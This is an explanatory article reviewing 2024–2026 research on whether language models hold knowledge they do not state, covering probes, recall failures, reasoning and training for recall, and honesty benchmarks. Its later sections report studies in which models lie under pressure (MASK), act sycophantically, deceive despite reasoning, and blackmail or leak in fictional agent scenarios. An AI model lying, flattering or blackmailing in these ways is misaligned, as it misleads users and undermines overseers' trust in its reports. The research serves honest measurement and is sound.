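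The real repair worked the same way. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold of about 2.9 on 29 of the logical patterns and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same result, and this requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples, which any user can add to a prompt, had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

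The right threshold depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and answer order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). A threshold fitted to one phrasing worked only partly for another, so someone would have to refit it for each prompt, usually without knowing what share of the claims is true. Probes have this problem too. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes ranked medical statements well, but the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the language.

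The constant YES seems to be a weakness of small models rather than a result of training that rewards agreeable answers. The version of Qwen3-0.6B from before that training already leaned strongly towards YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4-billion-parameter version didn't. Nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to hide that a conclusion was invalid.

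### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What should recover the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold, or worked examples |
| Concealment | near chance | ranks well | only a method that reads hidden states |
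| Absence | near chance | near chance | no way of reading the model as it stands |

The margin is a weighted sum of the entries in the model's final hidden state, so we can think of it as a probe whose weights came from the model's own training. "Concealment" here means that we could recover a verdict by using a probe with other weights, or one on an earlier layer, but not from the margin. It doesn't imply any intention to hide the verdict.

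Qwen3-0.6B shows mostly miscalibration, with some concealment. The new threshold brought it to 81% accuracy, while the probe reached 90%. The threshold, which requires no access to hidden states, therefore closes all but nine points of the 40-point gap between the model's answers and the probe.

The researchers built a second task to test whether the method would find knowledge that wasn't there. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions were the right answers to other puzzles, so a position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. The model again said YES to everything. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. With two or three moves, the margin reached only 0.587, but the probe reached 0.704. This is the paper's best evidence for concealment,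 and it fits poorly with the main claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the outputs. The knowledge is limited, though, since a probe with an AUC of 0.704 still ranks many incorrect positions above correct ones.

Changing the threshold also can't fix every fault in the outputs. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", the 4-billion-parameter model's margins had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margins still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed.

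### Does the probe's advantage survive in larger models?

On the logic checks, the probe's lead over the margin nearly vanished as the models grew. The last row uses unrounded figures:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
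| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's own answers look worse than the middle-sized model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its margin instead avoids that problem.

A probe that is only slightly more accurate than the model can still correct some of the model's errors. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 checks wrong, and the probe was right on 63% of those. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must also have gotten about 30 checks wrong that the model got right.

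The margin of the two larger models is already close to perfect, so a probe had hardly any room to beat it. I would therefore not conclude from this table that large models have no hidden knowledge. A harder task would be a better test of whether they do.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used one. They had two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then say whether each program was correct. They compared the probability of a "Yes" with a probe on the hidden states, using AUC, so a badly placed threshold can't account for any difference. The first column of figures shows how well each score worked when the probe's training programs were in the same programming language as the test programs, and the second when they were in a different one:

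| Model and score | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probability of Yes | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probability of Yes | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

When trained and tested on the same programming language, the probe led by 0.12 and 0.16, a larger lead than on the logic checks with a much smaller model. So the gap doesn't simply close as models get larger. The gpt-oss figures may overstate the gap, because the researchers made a reasoning model answer without reasoning. When the test language differed from the training language, the lead shrank to 0.035 for Qwen and almost nothing for gpt-oss. A general sense of whether code works should have carried over from Python to Java, so much of what the probes had learned was apparently specific to the programs they trained on.

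Campos and colleagues also tested how well each score could pick the correct program from several attempts at the same problem. After a change of language, every method had an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.64, and plain output probability did best for Qwen. The probes had mostly detected problems that the model tends to fail.

### What else a probe might be reading

A probe can predict correctness without detecting anything about truth, as long as wrong answers differ from right ones in some other way. Villuri and colleagues found this when they asked models to write out conclusions instead of judging them. They built a simple predictor from ten features of the visible answer, such as length, formatting and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this predictor had an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The predictor did well because these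 models usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

The marking method also affected the results. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the right keywords, the ten features and the probe scored about the same, at 0.870 and 0.856. Keyword marking depends partly on how an answer looks, so any probe that picks up on appearance scores higher under it. It was also more lenient, with 15.7% of the answers passing, compared with 5.5% under stricter judges.

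Even the logic checks were partly solvable this way. A probe given only the candidate conclusion, without its premises, had an AUC of 0.817, because a sentence with an added "not" often sounds odd on its own. When the false conclusion was instead a natural sentence that used the same words in swapped roles, that probe dropped to 0.592, while the probe also given the premises still reached 0.915. The hidden states therefore do seem to encode whether a conclusion follows from its premises, although the overall figure of 0.964 is inflated.

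*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the study in which surface features did about as well as a probe at reranking, also has a more striking result, but methods that didn't use the model's hidden states again did about as well. Its author, Kirin, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But a small language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens as ordinary text reached 0.770. On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needed, did as well as the hidden states (0.681 and 0.683). However, one of those facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new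 question. Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe also picked the right answer from two attempts at the same question 74% of the time. A simple classifier based on the words in the text did so 75% of the time.

If a probe mostly detects hard questions, it shouldn't matter much which model's hidden states it reads. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model, such as Qwen, would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. On the full sets of questions, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage.

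Models may still have private information about their own knowledge. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that a question is hard for Llama are also good predictors of whether Qwen will fail. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states on all three sets of factual questions, by about 5%. They still had no advantage on maths. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the largest advantage on factual questions was 0.034 AUC, averaged over layers.

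The lead on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as we would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact. But this lead is a small part of what these probes detect. On the factual questions, probes that read only the names and nouns from each question kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing, so much of the signal reflects whether the topic is familiar.

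A probe might also be detecting the model's judgement of its own answer. Models usually endorse their right answers, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn either correctness or the model's judgement. To separate the two, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, whether each of their answers was correct. The test compares right answers that the model confidently rejected with wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe for correctness should score the right answers higher, while a probe for the model's judgement should score the wrong ones higher.

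Lu took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers in one subject, either maths or the names of film actors, and used this direction to score answers in the other. In all eight tests, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed higher, in 57% to 87% of comparisons. Lu then split the direction into a part associated with the model's opinion and a part associated with correctness. In the new subject, the opinion part still tracked opinion every time, but the correctness part was worse than guessing at identifying correct answers, with an AUC below 0.5 in every test.

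These conflicts were deliberately selected, so they don't show how often a probe goes wrong in ordinary use, and a probe built more carefully than a difference of averages may do better. A method that follows the model's opinion is a poor way to find facts the model gets wrong, but it comes closer to showing what the model believes, which is what someone checking for honesty wants to know. However, Lu established the opinion by asking the model for it. If a probe only predicts what the model would say when asked, asking is easier, and a model that misreports its beliefs could misreport this opinion too. The opinion may also reflect how familiar or fluent an answer seems.

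### Why some knowledge may still be hidden

Tests by Gekhman and colleagues give defenders of hidden knowledge a good reply to the threshold result. The probe beat all three output-based scores, including P(True), which comes from asking the model whether each answer is correct. It was therefore picking up something that the model's responses to that question did not capture.

A misplaced threshold can't explain their gap either, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged. On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma is too likely to output yes, much like the tiny Qwen model. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because P(True) scores "BMW Group" the same as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" higher than "Volvo".

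The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions while P(True) had only an instruction. Worked examples might have improved P(True). I expect the probe would still have kept some of its lead, since worked examples barely changed the ranking on the logic checks, but those checks are a very different task. Gekhman and colleagues also define hidden knowledge as a lead over every possible output-based score, so beating three of them is at most partial evidence of it.

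The sceptical experiments have limits. Villuri and colleagues used made-up logic problems in English, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a task with one-word answers. A YES-or-NO question has a threshold that can be wrong, but an open question such as who makes the B58 has no such threshold, and the model has to come up with the name before anyone can ask it to check. The probes in *Masked by Consensus* use only the question, so they predict whether a model will succeed, not which answer is right. A model could have little private information about whether it will succeed but a good deal about which answer is right.

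In at least one setting, hidden states hold much more information than the usual output signals. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe detected the replacement with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. None of six measures of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens exceeded 0.70. These measures are a weaker baseline than the margin because they don't involve asking the model whether the earlier step is right, so a direct question might close part of this gap.

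The probe did little to improve the models' answers. Among problems with a replaced step, it was close to chance at predicting which ones the model would get wrong. When Goel and colleagues used it to choose between alternative next steps, the best result without any harm was on Llama 3.1 8B, where it corrected four answers and made none wrong. A probe can therefore reveal something that a model's ordinary outputs mostly miss while adding almost nothing to the model's score on an accuracy benchmark.

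## Would ordinary capability research close the gap anyway?

A new threshold can correct yes-or-no answers, but it can't help a model that has to produce the name "Volvo" itself. AI companies can help such a model by letting it write out some reasoning before it answers. They trained models to reason mainly to improve at mathematics and programming, so any improvement in recalling facts is largely a by-product. If this training already closes most of the knowledge gap, safety researchers have less reason to work on it.

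### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to find out which of a model's wrong answers concern facts it has stored. The benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

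Two tests check whether a model has stored the fact. In the first, the model sees the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. A chatbot might continue the article in some other reasonable way, so the second test replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. A model that fails both tests probably hasn't stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off for these tests because a model that reasons might work out the name from other facts.

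The model then answers four questions from recall, without the passage. Two ask which bassist formed the band with the three musicians from Friends Again, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language. The other two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with them. The model answers each question eight times, another model marks the answers, and the fact counts as known only if the model usually gets all four right. The researchers ran these questions both with and without reasoning.

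The tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest of the 13 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25 to 33% without reasoning.

### A thousand facts in GPT-5

The paper's figures for GPT-5 show what would happen to 1,000 such facts. The rows add up to 1,001 because of rounding.

| What happens to the fact | Facts |
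|---|---|
| Stored, and recalled without reasoning | 616 |
| Stored, and recalled only with reasoning | 215 |
| Stored, but not recalled even with reasoning | 122 |
| Not stored, but answered correctly with reasoning | 8 |
| Not stored, and not answered correctly | 40 |

GPT-5 has stored 953 of the facts (the first three rows) but can reliably give only 616 of them straight away. Reasoning recovers 215 of the other 337, or 64%. Across all the models specially trained to reason, this share was between 40% and 65%. Reasoning helps much less with facts that GPT-5 hasn't stored, producing the right answer for 8 of 48. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps the model find facts it already has. It isn't proof, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

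Even with reasoning, GPT-5 fails on 162 facts, 122 of which it has stored. Most of its remaining errors on this benchmark are therefore recall failures.

Requiring models to pass all four questions makes the gap look wider than it would to most users. Among stored facts, GPT-5 passed both forward questions 82.9% of the time and both reverse questions 74% of the time. These figures imply that it failed in both directions on only about 75 of the 337 facts. For the rest, it succeeded in one direction only. For example, it could name Paterson when asked about the band, but not the band when asked about Paterson. The models also had no special difficulty with reverse questions when given four options to choose from, so they could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

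Rare facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning helped more with rare facts, adding 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model relies on different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. Completing a passage and answering a question may therefore draw on partly separate records of the same fact, and a model that fails the question may lack the record it needs. But reasoning doesn't change any parameters, so GPT-5 must already have been able to access at least the 215 facts that reasoning recovered.

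### Why reasoning helps with questions that need none

Reasoning helps here, which is odd because saying who makes the Volvo B58 doesn't require working through any steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning can be turned on or off in all three, so they could compare each model with and without it. They asked 1,000 hard questions from SimpleQA-Verified and another 1,000 of the same four kinds as in *Inside-Out*, the study that included the B58 question.

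Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are right. Then pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 42%.

Reasoning's advantage lasted to 100 samples and often widened as the number of samples, k, grew. In some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. If reasoning only made a model's occasional right answers more frequent, the advantage should have disappeared as k grew, because enough samples would turn up those answers anyway. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that the models would hardly ever have given without it. Gemma, which this experiment did not include, was similarly unlikely to produce the answer "Volvo Buses".

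Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Every token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Adding filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

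The content of the reasoning also matters. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers suspected that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which they call factual priming. To test this, they extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. In the Nepal example, the first nine kings were enough for it to answer correctly. Overall, these short lists of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse.

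The method can also mislead a model, because the model may recall things that aren't true. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning whose facts passed a web search check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This gain is slightly larger than the one from reranking with a probe in *Inside-Out*, and it required no hidden states, though the web search brought in outside information.

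Reasoning affects models differently. Calderon and colleagues found that models specially trained to reason gave the right answer in more of the eight attempts when they did so. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because a prompt told them to, became more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. The gain in consistency may therefore depend on expensive training that AI companies are already paying for, though the models also differ in other ways.

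### Training models to reach their own facts

That training mostly uses problems in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, applied the same technique, reinforcement learning, to trivia. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model they trained, gpt-oss-20b, earned 1 point for an exact answer, half a point for a longer answer that contained it, and nothing otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The quality of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

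The table shows how often the model's answer contained the correct one:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the source of the training questions | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions, from real Google searches | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA, which requires combining facts | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions | 3.5% | 4.1% |

All of these gains except the one on SimpleQA were statistically significant. Training on correct examples of the model's own reasoning, without the trial and error, raised the TriviaQA score to only 63.8%. But Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in how the model reasoned. Its reasoning grew slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often just mentioned the right answer sooner. Some of the gain may come from better guessing.

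The gains don't require reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told their models to answer directly and rewarded correct answers. They also removed every test question about a fact in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during this training. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6%.

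Most of the newly correct answers were ones the models had already given occasionally. After training, one or two samples did as well as 16 or 32 had before, and with 256 samples the models' scores before and after training were much closer. Training also corrected about half of the errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6 to 13% of those where it had never appeared. A correct answer among 256 samples doesn't prove that a model had stored the fact, since some will be lucky guesses. Still, facts from outside the training questions became easier to produce, which is hard to explain unless the models had stored many of them.

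Training of this kind also uses rare successes. When Yang and colleagues trained only on questions that a model had failed 128 times in a row, they still got 83% of the full improvement on average. Over many more attempts, the model occasionally found a right answer, and the reward made such answers more common.

A gain of 15 points is far larger than the gain from probe-based reranking in *Inside-Out*, although the questions were different. The trained model also needs only one attempt at each question instead of a thousand.

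Companies are already investing in closing this gap. Both studies on reasoning and recall came from Google Research, working with a university. A team led by ByteDance developed its own training method in *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team gave a model an incomplete set of facts about a question and had it add the missing links from memory. A separate model then tried to answer the question using those additions, and the first model earned a reward if the answer was right. After this training and a second stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 43.4% on HotpotQA, up from 32.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.4%.

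The boundary between commercial and safety work isn't always clear, though. Several researchers at China's State Key Laboratory of AI Safety worked on *Beyond Reasoning*, but the paper presents its method as a way to improve recall and measures only accuracy.

### Is the gap closing in newer models?

In WikiProfile's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost the same share of the facts (97.5% and 98.1%), but the share that the model could not recall even with reasoning fell from 18.1% to 10.9%. Google therefore reduced recall failures through ordinary development, with no obvious contribution from honesty research. Among OpenAI's models, that share rose from 12.2% for GPT-5 to 17.6% for the later GPT-5.2, so newer models don't always improve on this measure.

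Making a model bigger is not enough to close the gap either. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. A larger model stores more facts, so there are more that it can fail to recall.

No published study appears to have repeated these tests on the leading models of late 2026. Those models do answer more factual questions correctly than earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an earlier version of the test with 56%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger. But the test doesn't distinguish facts a model has stored but fails to recall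 from facts it never stored, so better recall may explain only part of the rise.

Other recent studies suggest that a gap remains. In *ShadowBench* (2026), models had to retrieve facts about people, companies and other subjects without seeing the subject's name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 98% of questions about well-known subjects when given the name, but did significantly worse without it. Models of every size showed the same weakness.

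*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which several accounts exist. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to more than 97% of the questions, but their answers to 45 to 47% were incomplete. Reasoning made answers much more complete for some models but not for others. A test that accepts any one correct answer would not detect incomplete answers like these.

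In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied where recall goes wrong. They gave 16 open models, all from older families, the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. Among answers longer than one token, this hint fixed 40 to 50% of the errors in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint fixed about the same share of them.

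A first token can also give the answer away. Someone who knows that an Olympic host city starts with "P" can guess Paris without remembering the host. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a plausible wrong one to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Models continued the right one more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. They seem to distinguish the right start from a wrong one to some extent, but much of the improvement probably comes from the hint.

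Reasoning can also correct many of the errors that the hint fixed. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning for 62% of these errors. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was 77%. The hard part is choosing the right attempt without knowing the answer, and reranking struggled with this too.

### What this leaves for safety researchers

Commercial work is clearly reducing recall failures, though it hasn't eliminated them. A safety researcher who builds a probe to get a few more trivia questions right is competing with commercially funded methods that improve recall more and cost less to run. Such a project adds little, but it also does little harm, because developers would probably soon have made a similar improvement anyway.

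Ordinary training may leave part of the gap open in two cases. First, it needs correct answers to reward, so it can't directly teach a model to report facts that nobody can check. Probes trained on labelled answers have the same limitation. Second, reinforcement learning struggles when a model almost never produces the right answer. Neither *Beyond Reasoning* nor Ma and Hewitt found a clear improvement on SimpleQA.

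The main objection to leaving the problem to companies is that reasoning may help only a model that is trying to answer. When Qwen3 denies that China restricts Uyghur traditions, reasoning may help it recall the restrictions without making it mention them. Rewarding correct trivia answers wouldn't necessarily make it mention them either. On this view, the failures that matter for honesty are the ones that remain once models recall facts well.

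*Think Before You Lie* (2026) complicates this objection. The study had models choose between an honest and a dishonest option, sometimes with a downside to honesty. Models from several families chose the honest option more often when they had to reason first, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest. Reasoning can therefore affect whether a model answers honestly as well as what it can recall. But these models chose honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a model trained to conceal something.

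The reasoning also gave little warning of dishonesty. Gemini 3 Flash read samples of another model's reasoning and predicted which option that model would choose. Its predictions were correct for 97% of the samples that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, about as good as guessing. So even if reasoning makes models more honest on average, reading it may not reveal the cases where they still deceive.

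Even if the objection is right, some of the remaining failures are failures of memory rather than honesty. GPT-5 couldn't recall 122 of the stored facts even with reasoning, and it had no incentive to hide any of them. A probe that recovered those facts would only have solved a harder memory problem.

Better recall could still make withholding easier to find. Suppose a model had GPT-5's recall failures and also withheld 20 facts, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the withheld facts would be 20 of the 357 facts it had stored but did not state, or about 6%. With reasoning, they would be 20 of 142, or 14%. An auditor would have fewer recall failures to rule out, but would still need a method that works on the 20 withheld facts.

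## Does a more accurate model also become a more honest one?

Ordinary training is making models better at recalling facts. If models became more honest as they became more accurate, companies would already be improving both, and a higher score on factual questions would count as progress on honesty. To investigate this, a team led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, first checked whether popular safety tests measure anything other than general capability, then built a test that scores honesty and accuracy separately.

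### One capability score from twelve tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared how dozens of models scored on safety tests with how capable the models were in general. To measure capability, they collected each model's results on 12 common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test so that the average model got 0 and the scores had a variance of 1, and then added the results up with weights:

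capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on test j. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results that varies most across models. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so this combined score, called the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

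The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

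| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | few ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

More capable models did better on TruthfulQA but worse on sycophancy, although people associate both with honesty. The sycophancy result was almost the same (−65.6%) for base models, which have had only the first stage of training, so training models to please human raters can't be the whole explanation.

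The high figure for TruthfulQA makes sense given what the test measures. In the version Ren and colleagues used, the model picks an answer from a list, and the score is the share of questions it gets right. The test therefore compares the statement S with the fact T without establishing the belief B. To score well, a model has to both know the right answer and give it, so honesty plays some part, but a model can raise its score just by learning more facts. Ren and colleagues conclude that for chat models, performance on TruthfulQA "seems to be a rebrand for accuracy".

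### Two measures of calibration

Their results on calibration depend heavily on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The reason is that the Brier score contains a second ingredient. Let c be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and p the share of such answers that are right. Averaged over the questions,

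Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, and the RMS measure is the square root of its average. The second term, called refinement, doesn't involve the model's confidence at all, and it shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right. Three invented models, each with the same confidence on every question, show the effect:

| Model | Right answers (p) | Confidence (c) | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
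|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

Lower is better in both columns. Model C is the least accurate but is perfectly calibrated, while B is badly underconfident. B still has a much better Brier score than C. A company could therefore train a more accurate model whose confidence is less reliable, and present its better Brier score as progress on calibration.

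### What a correlation across models can't show

The correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores doesn't establish that every method that raises a score is capability research, because it compares models that differ in size, training data and much else. A method such as inference-time intervention leaves a model's size and training fixed, so greater scale can't explain its gain. Similarly, Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score is misleading for comparing models but may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

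They don't think telling people to hold the model constant is enough. Once a measure is popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores by building a more capable model. They cite research on corrupted images, where later work moved away from metrics that controlled for capability. This is a fair worry about how people will use a benchmark, but it doesn't undermine an experiment that did hold the model constant. The better reason to doubt that steering made LLaMA more honest is that TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that has stopped misreporting its beliefs from one that has started to retrieve better ones.

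A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero but would be useless.

The figures also come from the models available at the time, the strongest of which were open models such as Llama 3 70B, and these relationships can change. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they had absorbed more misconceptions, but the trend later reversed.

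*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the analysis on newer models, but it tested the safety of AI agents and did not include TruthfulQA or sycophancy. Across 21 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had weakened. Among models from the same developer, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others, with an average of −0.14. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore come from differences between developers.

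They also found that small samples can be very misleading. One safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. That measure came from a test in which models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and it counts only the safe records labelled correctly. The test's headline score, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. A program that labelled everything unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on that score.

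These newer results fit the central finding of *Safetywashing*, that some safety scores mostly track capability and others don't. They are also a reason to trust any individual correlation less.

The sycophancy figure in particular may not describe current models. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model abandoned a correct answer 0.04% of the time in an internal test where a user confidently stated a wrong one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as less sycophantic overall than earlier models. The companies ran their own tests rather than repeating the original one, but the results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy in a highly capable model.

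### Comparing what a model states with what it believes

To separate honesty from accuracy, a test has to find B. The MASK benchmark, which many of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* went on to build, does this by asking the model the same thing with and without a reason to lie. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The test works as follows:

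1. Give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. It might call for a press statement or a grant proposal, for instance. The model's reply is S.
2. Ask the model about the proposition neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, ask two related questions as well. If the answers are all consistent, they give B. If not, the model has no belief on this point.
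3. Have another language model work out which version of the proposition each reply supports, and compare the results. If S differs from B, the model lied. If they match, it was honest. Comparing B with T gives accuracy.

Some replies under pressure commit to neither side. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so these evasive replies raise it, as do examples where the model has no belief.

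Ren and colleagues checked the automated marking against human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure to lie and let it say that its earlier statement was false. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time, which is good evidence that most of these statements were not simple mistakes.

Most of the 30 models in the original study lied readily. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a correlation of 87.3%) but lower on honesty (−59.9%).

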